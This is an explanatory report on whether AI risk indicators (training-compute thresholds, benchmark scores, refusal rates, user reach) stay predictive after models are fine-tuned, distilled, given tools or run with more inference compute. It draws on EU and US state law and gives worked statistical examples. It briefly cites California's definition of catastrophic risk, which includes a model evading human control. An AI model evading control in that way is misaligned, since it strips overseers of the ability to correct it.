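# Which AI risk indicators stay predictive as models are fine-tuned, distilled, given tools or scaled at inference time

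## Risk indicators in AI regulation and what it means for one to stay predictive

A risk indicator is a measurable quantity that regulators and developers use to judge how dangerous an AI model may be. Nobody can measure in advance the harm a model will do, so they measure something easier, such as the computation used to train it, its score on a test, how often it refuses harmful requests, or how many people use it. An indicator's predictive validity is how well it predicts what it stands in for, and its usefulness depends on this. Researchers established that validity, or lawmakers assumed it, for certain kinds of models used in certain ways, but both the models and their uses then change.

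Suppose a company trains a language model with 8 × 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), 20% below the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act. At release the model is a chatbot, and it answers a question about network security in about a thousand tokens, the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes. Six months later, a customer connects the same model to a command line and a web browser and lets it use two million tokens on a task. Now it can try an attack on a server, read the error message, and try something else, hundreds of times over. Nobody has retrained the model, so its training compute is still 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and a regulator who looks only at that figure sees no difference. The example is invented, but customers often give models tools and larger token budgets in this way.

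### What the law wants from an indicator

The AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", by which the European Commission means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from others with an equivalent impact. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which assessors judge with technical tools that include indicators and benchmarks. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel.

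The threshold creates a presumption rather than a definition, so a provider above it can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do, as Technology's Legal Edge explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model below the threshold carries no presumption either way. Providers therefore have strong reason to object when the threshold catches a harmless model, but little reason to report a dangerous one that it misses, so someone else may have to notice it.

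The European Commission's text of *Recital 111* gives the reasoning behind the threshold. Recitals explain a law's purpose but aren't binding by themselves. This one describes training compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capability, given the state of the art when the Act entered into force in August 2024. Under the recital, thresholds and benchmarks should be "strong predictors of generality, its capabilities and associated systemic risk". An indicator is therefore meant to predict three things, and it could easily predict one but not another. The drafters also expected measurements to become outdated, writing that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release and that the threshold should move as algorithms and hardware improve.

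The recital's target also moves. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced models can do, so the bar rises with every new frontier model, while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until the Commission amends it. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets a fixed target. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of a model contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A model two years behind the frontier that can coach someone through making a pathogen would be unremarkable under the recital's definition but still alarming under California's. An indicator can therefore remain predictive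 of one target after it stops predicting the other, so anyone who calls an indicator "predictive" ought to name the outcome it predicts.

California's compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, and New York and Illinois have followed California. California's SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. All three count the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) towards the total. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

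### Five kinds of indicator

*Annex XIII* of the AI Act is the closest thing to an official list of indicators, with seven criteria for the Commission to weigh when it designates a model. Three of them are inputs: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the size or quality of the training data, and training compute, which may be indicated by cost, time or energy. Much of their appeal is that a developer can estimate them before training begins. Whether they also describe the resulting model is an empirical question. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above the American training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations at a handful, with about 30 projected by 2027.

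General capability scores come from tests of broad ability, such as exam questions, programming and mathematics, and researchers often average many of them into one figure. Dangerous-capability tests are narrower and check whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, break into a network, or escape its developer's control. Annex XIII covers both under one criterion, lettered (e) in the text from the Council of the European Union. This criterion includes benchmarks and evaluations generally, including how readily a model learns new tasks, how autonomously it works, and what tools it can access. The EU's scheme therefore considers tools only when the Commission decides on an individual model, and not in the 10^25 presumption. The chatbot with the command line could still be placed in the systemic-risk class this way if someone brought it to the Commission's attention.

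The state laws leave dangerous-capability tests largely to the companies. Under SB 53, a frontier-model developer with annual revenue above $500 million must set its own thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, assess its models against them, and publish its approach. The law applies only above a compute threshold, so it does not require these more informative tests for a model that the compute threshold wrongly excludes.

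Behavioural safety measures record what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Examples are the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of its answers that raters judge harmful. Annex XIII has no behavioural criterion. Behaviour becomes relevant after a model is placed in the systemic-risk class, when its provider must document adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and any adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning. Leaving refusals out of classification is defensible if the question is what a model could do for the most malicious user, since further training can change what it refuses. The idea of using behavioural measures in classification is still being studied, though. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, included a study of safety benchmarks among the six on model classification that it released in October 2025.

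Unlike the other indicators, reach measures how many people use a model. Annex XIII also contains a presumption about reach, that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it. The number of registered end-users is a separate criterion with no threshold. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), another of the six studies, gives the fullest treatment of reach, though the Commission has not adopted its views. It counts only people who interact with a model directly, which includes someone typing into a chatbot but not someone reading an article the chatbot wrote. Counting such readers would put every internet user within reach of every large model and make the number useless.

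Röttger and colleagues are mainly concerned about bias. A slight political slant in a model's answers may matter a good deal across millions of conversations, even if it hardly matters in one. Any reasonably capable model can have such a slant, so this risk requires neither frontier capability nor a malicious user. They think reach alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe, but that its harms are almost certainly happening already. It is unclear whether EU law lets reach count on its own, and they claim only that a reach criterion may have a legal basis. Recital 111 mentions reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities, but Article 3(65), which they quote, defines systemic risk as specific to high-impact capabilities.

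Counting users is hard because providers can't always see them. A company that runs a chat interface can count the registered users who sent more than a set number of requests to a given model in a month. A company that sells access through an API, the interface by which other software calls a model, sees a single customer, which may be running an app with many thousands of users. Röttger and colleagues would have the app's operator report as well, and accept some double counting. They reject public stand-ins such as downloads, GitHub stars and search volume, because these track popularity and can't be tied to use within the EU in a given month. They also reject surveys, because people rarely know which version of a model they are using. They suggest that reach should become relevant at millions of users and that providers should report it every month.

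If a popular model splits into fifty tuned variants and each counts as a separate model, that per-version count divides the same audience into fifty smaller numbers, even though the total influence hasn't changed.

### From indicator to harm

Predicting harm from these indicators involves two steps. First, the indicator has to predict capability, meaning what the model can do for a competent user in the setting where that person uses it. Second, capability has to predict harm, which also depends on motive, access and safeguards. Training compute predicts harm only if both steps hold. A dangerous-capability test measures capability directly, though under laboratory conditions. A refusal rate is relevant to the second step because it bears on whether a user can access a capability the model has. Reach largely bypasses the first step and multiplies the harm from each use.

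The first link can partly survive a change, with the indicator still ranking models correctly even though a given score no longer means what it did. In an invented example, an agency regards a success rate of 60% on some set of hacking tasks as dangerous, and it tests models bare, without tools. Models A, B and C score 40, 50 and 65, so it flags C. Users then give all three the same tools, and each gains 15 points, raising the scores to 55, 65 and 80. The order is unchanged, which is called rank stability. But the indicator has lost its calibration, because a bare score of 50 used to go with a safe model and now goes with a dangerous one. Two models are now above the danger line and the bare test flags only one of them, a miss rate of 50%. The agency can fix this simply by lowering its line on the bare test from 60 to 45, which flags both.

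Suppose instead that the tools help unevenly, and the three models reach 70, 55 and 75. A and C are now dangerous, but the bare test still flags only C, so the miss rate is again 50%. To catch A, the agency has to lower its threshold to 40, which also flags B, a model that is harmless by the agency's own standard. Once a change reorders the models like this, no threshold on the old indicator will separate them cleanly. A drop in average accuracy is therefore a poor summary of what has gone wrong, because it doesn't show whether the agency needs a new threshold, as in the first example, or a new test, as in this one.

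Six kinds of change can do this sort of damage, and they do it in different places.

*Algorithmic progress* means better methods that reach the same capability with less training compute. Existing models don't change, but a given FLOP count indicates more capability in later models than in earlier ones. This weakens the first link for compute in particular, since a test score means much the same however little compute the developer needed to reach it. In its findings for SB 53, the California legislature anticipated a similar problem, acknowledging that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and may call for more legislation.

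*Inference-time compute* is the computation a model uses when it answers or acts, often measured as a token budget. The EU's compute count excludes it because recital 111 includes only work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Inference-time compute can also make test scores less predictive, because each score applies only to the budget used in the test, and a user with a hundred times that budget may have a more capable model.

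*Tools* reach a model through a scaffold, the surrounding software that also supplies memory and a loop in which to plan and act. Tools can break both links, because they raise what the model can do and also turn its advice into action. That removes a person between the model's output and the harm who might have hesitated or made a mistake. Under the state laws, harm from a model combined with other software does not count as catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to it, but in a scaffold the model usually makes the decisions.

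*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. It most obviously affects behavioural measures, because it can change what a model is willing to do while leaving most of its knowledge in place. It can also teach the model a specialism that a general score does not cover. These changes can add very little to the model's total training compute. A customer who spends 10^21 FLOP on tuning the model from the opening example raises its total by about 0.01%. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act recognises that not every modification or fine-tuning should produce a new model.

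*Distillation* trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can gain much of the teacher's ability with far less training compute of its own, so its compute can understate its capability. The recital's mention of synthetic data generation suggests that the compute used to produce the teacher's answers counts towards the student's total, but the wording leaves open whether the teacher's own training does. The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 also treated a model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The New York State Senate's amending bill replaced that text with the 10^26 definition, which has no distillation clause.

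*Post-deployment gains* are capabilities that a released model acquires later, through new tools, prompts, scaffolds or tuning. The category overlaps with several of the others but is defined by when the gains occur. Any indicator reading describes a model on the day of measurement, tested with the techniques known then. This limitation matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and modify. Their developers may never hear of other people's improvements, and the release-day reading can remain the only one.

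## How to test whether an indicator still predicts after a model is changed

In the invented example of models A, B and C, an agency could repair its bare test by lowering the threshold when tools helped every model equally, but not when they helped unevenly. To tell which case applies, an agency needs scores for the same models before and after the change. It has to check separately whether the models keep their order (rank stability), whether a given score still corresponds to the same level of capability (calibration), and whether the legal threshold still puts each model on the correct side. Two error rates measure the last of these. The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that score below the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models that score above it.

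*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) treats benchmarks as measuring instruments and argues that any inference from a score needs conditions that justify it. Regulators draw different kinds of inferences. An agency with enough staff to inspect five models needs to know only which five rank highest, so rank stability is enough. A law that sets a numerical threshold, such as 10^25 FLOP, also depends on calibration, at least near the threshold.

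### One equation for the three questions

A simple equation covers most of what can go wrong:

y = αx + β + ε

Here x is a model's score before the change and y is its score afterwards. The slope α and the intercept β are the same for every model, while ε is the remaining difference for each model, for instance because a scaffold happens to suit it. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) uses an equation of this form to explain why rankings of AI agents hold up better than their scores.

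When the slope α is 1, β adds the same number of points to every model's score. The order of the models doesn't change, but if β is positive, every old score now understates capability, and an agency that leaves its danger line in place will miss any model less than β points below it. Any other positive slope also preserves the order, but the size of the error then depends on the score. With α = 1.5 and β = 0, a model that used to score 10 gains 5 points and one that used to score 60 gains 30. If the slope is zero, the old score carries no information about the new one, and if it is negative, the order reverses.

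So when α is positive, only ε can shuffle the models. Take two models, i and j, with i ahead before the change. Model i stays ahead only if

α(xᵢ − xⱼ) + (εᵢ − εⱼ) > 0

Two models keep their order only if the old gap between them, multiplied by α, is larger than any extra gain the change gave the weaker model. Swaps are rare between models that start far apart and common between models that start close together. No cut-off worked for models A and B because they swapped order and ended up on opposite sides of the danger line.

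Researchers usually measure order with a rank correlation. Spearman's ρ is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, so it is 1 when the order is unchanged and −1 when it is reversed. Kendall's τ counts pairs of models instead, and (τ + 1)/2 is the chance that a randomly chosen pair is in the right order. A τ of 0.80 therefore means that 90% of pairs are correct. For calibration the common measure is

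R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the forecast for each model and ȳ is the average of the actual scores. R² is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for forecasts no better than giving every model the average, and it can go below zero.

The calibration check needs adjusting for training compute, because FLOP and test scores have different units and nobody expects α to be 1. An analyst can first fit α and β on unchanged models, using the logarithm of compute as x, and then check whether the same line fits the changed models. If it does, the indicator has kept its calibration.

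### Six models and a new scaffold

In a hypothetical example, six models take a hacking test without tools, and an agency treats any score above 45 as dangerous. Someone then connects each model to a new scaffold and repeats the test.

| Score before | Score after | Dangerous after the change? | Old score above 45? | Old score above 31? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | no | no | no |
| 20 | 35 | no | no | no |
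| 30 | 41 | no | no | no |
| 40 | 58 | yes | no | yes |
| 50 | 63 | yes | yes | yes |
| 60 | 79 | yes | yes | yes |

The models rank in the same order before and after the change, so ρ is 1.0. But if the agency uses each old score as its forecast of the new one, every forecast is 11 to 19 points too low. The squared errors add up to 1,344, and the squared deviations of the new scores from their average add up to about 2,163, so R² is only about 0.38. A cutoff of 45 on the old scores catches the models that scored 50 and 60 but misses the one that rose from 40 to 58, so one of the three dangerous models gets through.

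The agency can fix this by fitting the equation. Least squares gives α of about 1.10 and β of about 11.1, which raises R² to 0.98. Solving 45 = 1.10x + 11.1 gives the old score that now corresponds to the danger line, about 31. A cut-off at 31 flags all three dangerous models and no harmless ones. No models swapped places because neighbouring models are now about 11 points apart on the fitted line, while ε never exceeds about 3.2 points in either direction.

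The forecast for a model at 31 is exactly 45, so that model has roughly an even chance of being dangerous. An agency that worries more about misses than false alarms can set a lower cut-off. If ε is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 3 points, the agency needs a cut-off of about 26 to flag every model with more than a 5% chance of exceeding 45. That cut-off also flags the harmless model at 30. The AI Act gives a reason to prefer a lower cut-off, since providers have more incentive to contest false alarms than to report misses.

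A high rank correlation doesn't guarantee that an indicator can separate dangerous models from the rest. For example, if the third and fourth models swap new scores, the model that scored 30 before the change scores 58 after it, and the model that scored 40 scores 41. Fourteen of the fifteen pairs are still in order and ρ is still 0.94. But the model at 30 is now dangerous and the one at 40 isn't, so every cut-off misclassifies at least one model. If the top two models swap instead, ρ is again 0.94, but the cut-off at 31 still classifies every model correctly. A regulator therefore needs to see the errors at the cut-off as well as ρ.

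It matters, too, what ε consists of. Some of it is luck in the choice of tasks, which shrinks as testers add more of them. Some of it is a real interaction, because certain models work better with certain scaffolds, and extra tasks only measure that advantage more precisely. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separate the two parts statistically. They measure how reliably a test ranks the underlying models on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that with unlimited tasks this reliability can reach at most

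σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA / n)

where σ²_M is the variance between models, σ²_MA is the variance of the interaction between models and scaffolds, and n is the number of scaffolds in the test. If the interaction varies half as much as the models do, testing with one scaffold can never get above 0.67, but four scaffolds raise the ceiling to 0.89. An agency that keeps adding questions to a test with one scaffold may be spending its money on the wrong thing.

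### Holding out a whole type of change

The agency in the worked example chose α, β and the cut-off after seeing the new scores, so a good fit to those scores doesn't show that the repair will predict new ones. The usual solution is to fit the equation on some models and test its forecasts on the rest. But if the analyst picks the test models at random, nearly all of them will have close relatives in the fitting data, with the same scaffold or developer, or even the same base model at a different setting. Success then shows that the indicator works for similar models, but a regulator wants to know whether it will work for a scaffold that nobody has released yet.

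The better test holds out a whole type of change. With data on five scaffolds, an analyst removes every model that ran on one of them, fits α, β and the cut-off on the other four, and forecasts the models on the missing scaffold. The analyst records the rank correlation, R² and the errors at the line, then repeats this for each of the other scaffolds. The same procedure works for fine-tuning methods, distillation teachers or token budgets. The analyst has to make every choice that depends on data, including the cut-off, after removing the held-out group, or information about that group leaks into the forecast.

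Ndzomga forecast agents' full scores on eight benchmarks from a subset of the tasks, holding out agents in several ways (an agent here is a model together with its scaffold). Leaving out one agent at a time gave a ρ of 0.95 and an R² of 0.90. Leaving out a whole scaffold gave a ρ of 0.92 but an R² of only 0.65. Both sets of results are optimistic because they use the best way of choosing tasks on each benchmark. Unfamiliar scaffolds may not explain the whole drop in R², which fell further, to 0.54, when Ndzomga held out a random fifth of the agents at once. Small test groups probably make R² erratic, so an analyst should compare each held-out type of change with random groups of the same size before attributing a drop to the change. Six of the seven benchmarks in the scaffold comparison also had only two scaffolds, so forecasts for one were based entirely on data from the other.

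Developers can also serve as groups. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, forecast models' scores on graduate-level science questions from their scores on coding tasks, leaving out one developer at a time. The average error was about 9 points overall, but it was nearly twice as large for Anthropic's models (12.4 points) as for OpenAI's (6.5). These figures are rough because most of the scores come from the companies themselves.

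How much to hold out is partly a judgement about which cases are too similar to those used for prediction. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, forecast scores on each of four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid work, from eleven other benchmarks, including the other three economic ones. Zhu acknowledges that withholding all four together would have been a sharper test. Under any design, an analyst can hold out only kinds of change that already exist.

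### When the same score means a different ability

The equation treats a score as a single number, which can also hide differences in what models can do. For example, a test might have 50 arithmetic questions and 50 questions about planning an attack. One model gets 20 of each right and scores 40. With a calculator, it gets all 50 arithmetic questions right but still only 20 of the planning questions, so it scores 70. Another model scores 70 without a calculator by getting 35 of each right. The two have the same score, but the second is much better at planning attacks.

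Psychologists would say that this test lacks measurement invariance, the property that a test measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. They often describe each test question, or item, with a small equation of its own:

item score = ν + λθ + noise

Here θ is the underlying ability. The loading λ is how strongly the item score depends on that ability, and the intercept ν is the expected score on the item for someone of average ability.

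Invariance comes in degrees. *Exchange and Communal Orientations (ECO) scale*, a study of a relationship questionnaire, compares 456 people in Poland with 441 in the United States. Configural invariance requires the same items to belong together in both countries. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, which lets researchers compare correlations. Scalar invariance adds equal intercepts, which researchers need before they can attribute a difference in average scores to a difference in the thing measured. According to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, researchers can't compare scores between groups at all if even configural invariance fails.

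For a regulator, the groups would be models before and after a change. A regulator that keeps one cut-off for bare models and for models with tools is assuming scalar invariance between them, usually without checking it. The check matters because β does not distinguish between two explanations. The new scores might be 11 points higher because the models can now do more of what the agency fears, in which case the agency needs a lower cut-off. Or they might be higher because the change made some items easy without affecting the ability of interest, in which case it needs a different test.

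One way to tell them apart is to look for differential item functioning, in which models of equal ability from two groups perform differently on a particular item. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) runs a check of this sort on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, grouping models by architecture family. Finding models of equal ability is difficult, however. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), which compares versions of a benchmark in different languages, points out that such matching is ill-defined when the language itself affects how well models do overall. Tools create the same problem. That paper's alternative is to check whether the items keep the same order across versions, for example from easiest to hardest. In the calculator example, the order would change because the arithmetic questions would all move to the easy end.

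### Why an indicator can work in general and fail near the line

Training compute can separate a small model that runs on a phone from a frontier model, but regulators can already tell those apart. The doubtful cases are models close to the regulatory threshold, where the same indicator may be nearly useless. Statisticians call the cause range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when the data cover only a small part of the indicator's range.

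*Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) demonstrates the effect with 1,000 simulated university applicants. The entrance test correlated at 0.57 with later success among all applicants, but at only 0.37 among the top 20%, who were chosen on the test and school grades together. A little of the drop occurs because good grades can make up for a poor test, but removing that effect raised the correlation only to 0.40. The rest is due to the narrower range of scores among those chosen.

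A formula by the psychologist Robert Thorndike connects the two correlations. Rearranged to give the one in the narrow group, it is

r_narrow = r_all / √(r_all² + u²(1 − r_all²))

where u is the indicator's standard deviation among all models divided by its standard deviation in the narrow group. Suppose that compute correlates at 0.8 with capability across all models, and varies a quarter as much near the line, so that u = 4. The correlation near the line is then only about 0.32. Compute has gone from explaining 64% of the differences in capability to explaining 10%, although α, β and the spread of ε are all unchanged. The models are simply too close together for x to outweigh ε.

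The formula assumes a straight-line relation and errors of the same size at every level. It has also been tested less on yes-or-no outcomes, which are what a danger line produces. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that researchers had studied Thorndike's corrections widely for continuous outcomes but not for yes-or-no ones.

Admissions researchers use the formula to correct the low figure upwards because a university tests every applicant. Regulators usually should not make this correction. Their decisions are difficult only for models near the threshold, so the low figure is the relevant one, and quoting 0.8 would overstate how well the threshold works.

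A separate problem is that outcomes may be missing for the cases an indicator screens out, just as a university never learns how its rejected applicants would have done. SB 53's compute threshold leaves a similar gap, because data that include only models above the threshold can't show how many dangerous models fall below it. Zimmermann and colleagues describe a study of learner drivers that avoided this problem by letting people who had failed the theory test take the practical test anyway. The equivalent for AI would be to run the full set of dangerous-capability tests on a sample of models below the threshold.

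### No misses among ten

Suppose an agency does this and finds ten dangerous models, all of which the indicator had flagged. If the true miss rate is p and the ten models are independent, the chance of seeing no misses is (1 − p)^10. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.26, so the 95% upper bound on the true miss rate is about 26%. Bringing the bound below 10% takes 29 dangerous models without a miss, and below 5% takes 59. In the six-model example, the corrected cut-off missed none of three dangerous models, so the true miss rate could be as high as 63% by the same bound, which doesn't account for the agency having chosen the cut-off on those same models.

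Only dangerous models count towards this bound. Testing 200 harmless chatbots helps to estimate how often the indicator raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a dangerous model. Ten fine-tuned copies of one base model are not ten independent cases, because whatever makes the indicator fail on one is likely to make it fail on the others. Only a handful of models have passed the American compute threshold so far, so regulators may wait years for 59 distinct dangerous ones. Fitting the equation makes better use of scarce data, since harmless models also help to estimate α, β and the spread of ε, but it assumes that the pattern among harmless models continues among dangerous ones.

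### What the indicator should predict

Counting misses presupposes that someone knows which models are dangerous. No available outcome settles that question, so the choice of outcome shapes the result.

The cheapest option is to repeat the same test after the change, as in the worked example, and an agency can do this for every model. However, any flaw in the test then affects both x and y, so a test of something irrelevant could show perfect rank stability.

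Another test or a practical task gives a more independent outcome. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) distinguishes criterion validity, meaning that scores correlate with a relevant outside outcome, from incremental validity, meaning that a score adds information beyond general capability. A hacking test could have criterion validity but no incremental validity if an average of exam scores predicted successful break-ins just as well. But *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examines 56 benchmarks, warns that the benchmark used to check a new one may itself be invalid. It also finds that benchmarks with the same format sometimes correlate more strongly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. An agency checking a multiple-choice indicator should therefore prefer an outcome that isn't multiple-choice.

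For the link from indicator to capability, the most convincing outcome measure is probably how much skilled, determined testers can get out of each model with good tools, fine-tuning and a large token budget. This is too expensive to do for many models, and it gives only a lower bound on capability because of the elicitation gap, the difference between what a test drew out of a model and what a better setup would. If testers wrongly conclude that a model is harmless, the agency doesn't count the indicator's failure to flag it as a miss, so the indicator looks better than it is.

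Behavioural measures such as refusal rates need to be checked against outcomes from real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates. They describe how a set of prompts stands in for safety and a number then stands in for the answers. Few benchmarks connect that number to anything measured in the field. The researchers point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm users encounter.

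Controlled trials with people can measure something closer to actual harm, which is how much a model helps someone carry out a dangerous task, but they are slow and cover few models. Recorded incidents are actual harm, but they are rare and depend on more than the model's capabilities. A highly capable model available only to a few vetted customers may cause no incidents, while a weaker one with millions of users causes many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world.

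## Algorithmic progress and training-compute thresholds

Training compute has more legal weight than any other risk indicator, even though it measures only how much arithmetic was used to train a model. Lawmakers could rely on it because of scaling laws, the finding that models of the same design make steadily smaller errors in predicting text as training compute increases. Models with smaller errors usually also score better on broad tests.

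Compute is also practical to regulate. The figure is available before training begins and is easy to calculate, and Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that a cloud company renting out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Because compute roughly tracks cost, a threshold mostly affects firms that can afford the paperwork. Heim and Koessler also think a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute to stay below it generally ends up with a weaker model.

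For many language models the estimate takes one line. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 give the approximation

C ≈ 6PD

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. A model with 150 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold.

Scaling laws describe errors in predicting text, which are less closely tied to any particular ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, finds that compute correlates weakly with performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on a single task. This is a problem for a regulator worried mainly about one task, such as designing a pathogen.

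### Effective compute

Suppose a better way of filtering data lets a developer match an old model with half the training compute. The efficiency gain is then 2. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives the usual definition:

effective compute = efficiency gain × physical compute

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g every year, a capability that once needed C₀ FLOP needs only C₀ / g^t after t years. At 3x a year, a capability that needed 10^25 FLOP needs about 3.7 × 10^23 three years later. At 6x a year, it needs about 4.6 × 10^22. A developer who uses 10^25 FLOP three years later can train a model that would have taken about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods if efficiency grew 3x a year, or about 2.2 × 10^27 if it grew 6x.

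In the equation y = αx + β + ε, where x is the logarithm of compute, steady progress of this kind raises β every year and leaves α unchanged. Models from the same year, built with equally good methods, keep their order, but the indicator loses calibration. An agency could restore it by dividing its threshold by g each year, provided it knows g.

### How fast methods improve

Until 2025, the standard estimate of algorithmic progress was 3x a year. It came from a study of language models between 2012 and 2023 that considered only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The estimate had an uncertainty range of 1.5x to 64x, according to Epoch AI.

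A newer estimate of 6x comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They first turned 1,324 results, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one capability score per model. They then assumed that

capability = k ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is how much extra compute helps and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To find k they needed models of different sizes built by the same recipe, and only three families had enough data: Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models each. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168) a year, which is about 6.

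The estimated rate of algorithmic progress depends heavily on those twelve models. It is 4x a year with the k from Llama 2 alone and 20x with the k from Llama 3.1. The full range runs from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a much higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). In it, Scher estimates how much less compute other developers need each year to match an existing capability. For each score level on an index of ten benchmarks, Scher finds the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their training compute over time. The median line falls by a factor of 16 a year, and a weighted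 average of the lines falls by a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

The median of 16x is more believable than the weighted average. The line falls by a factor of about 30,000 a year at one score level and only 2 at another, which suggests that a few unusual models determine the slopes. When Scher removed two possible outliers, Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, the weighted average dropped to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. Scher's overall guess is 20x, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

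Much of the gap between 6x and 16x comes from differences in what the two studies measure. Ho and colleagues estimate how fast methods improve at the frontier and exclude models they know to be distilled. Scher includes distilled models, which is reasonable because a company trying to catch up can learn from the answers of the model it is chasing. Scher also scores reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, at their highest effort, so extra inference-time compute offsets some of the savings in training compute. A commenter on the post objected that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks in the index.

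The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the method. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* notes that in older work on image recognition, a hard target makes better algorithms seem to explain nearly all of the gain, because early models might have needed enormous compute to reach it. An easy target makes algorithms look less important.

Estimates can also mislead when they agree. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures that imply the compute requirement halves every six to eight months, which is a 3x to 4x reduction per year. But one is derived from the falling price of running models, which is a different quantity from the compute needed to train them.

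These estimates also don't show whether large and small models benefit equally. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared a modern transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer's efficiency gain was 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP and 26x at 3 × 10^16. If gains grow with scale like this, α changes along with β, and dividing the threshold by the same number every year is the wrong correction. Small models would be improving more slowly than the frontier figures imply. But the experiment stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold, so it is weak evidence about models near that threshold. Epoch AI's author also suspects that better training data explains more of the progress than better algorithms do, and gives a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

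A regulator who wants to know when a dangerous capability will be achievable with little compute should care most about the catch-up rate, even though it is noisy. At a rate of 3x a year, it takes about 25 months before someone can match a given model with a tenth of its training compute. At 6x it takes about 15 months, and at 16x about 10 months.

### What counts as training compute

A threshold also depends on which computation a developer has to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They had reasonable grounds in 2024: scaling laws were about pre-training, the later stages (post-training) usually took around 1% as much compute, and developers repeat those stages so often that remeasuring them each time would be burdensome. The second reason has since weakened. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.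 In a 2025 essay written with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training.

The EU counts more. Under the Commission's guidelines, a provider should generally include all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and in particular anything that directly changed its parameters, which covers the updates made in reinforcement learning. If the provider trained on private synthetic data, the total includes the compute that generated it, even for samples it threw away. A provider that starts from an existing model's weights, or merges several models, also adds the compute that went into those weights. (A company that modifies someone else's model faces a separate test, which Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI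 guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* puts at a third of the original training compute.)

Providers need not count compute used for safety evaluations, failed experiments, training reward models (which grade answers during reinforcement learning), or training a distillation teacher. They also need not count compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

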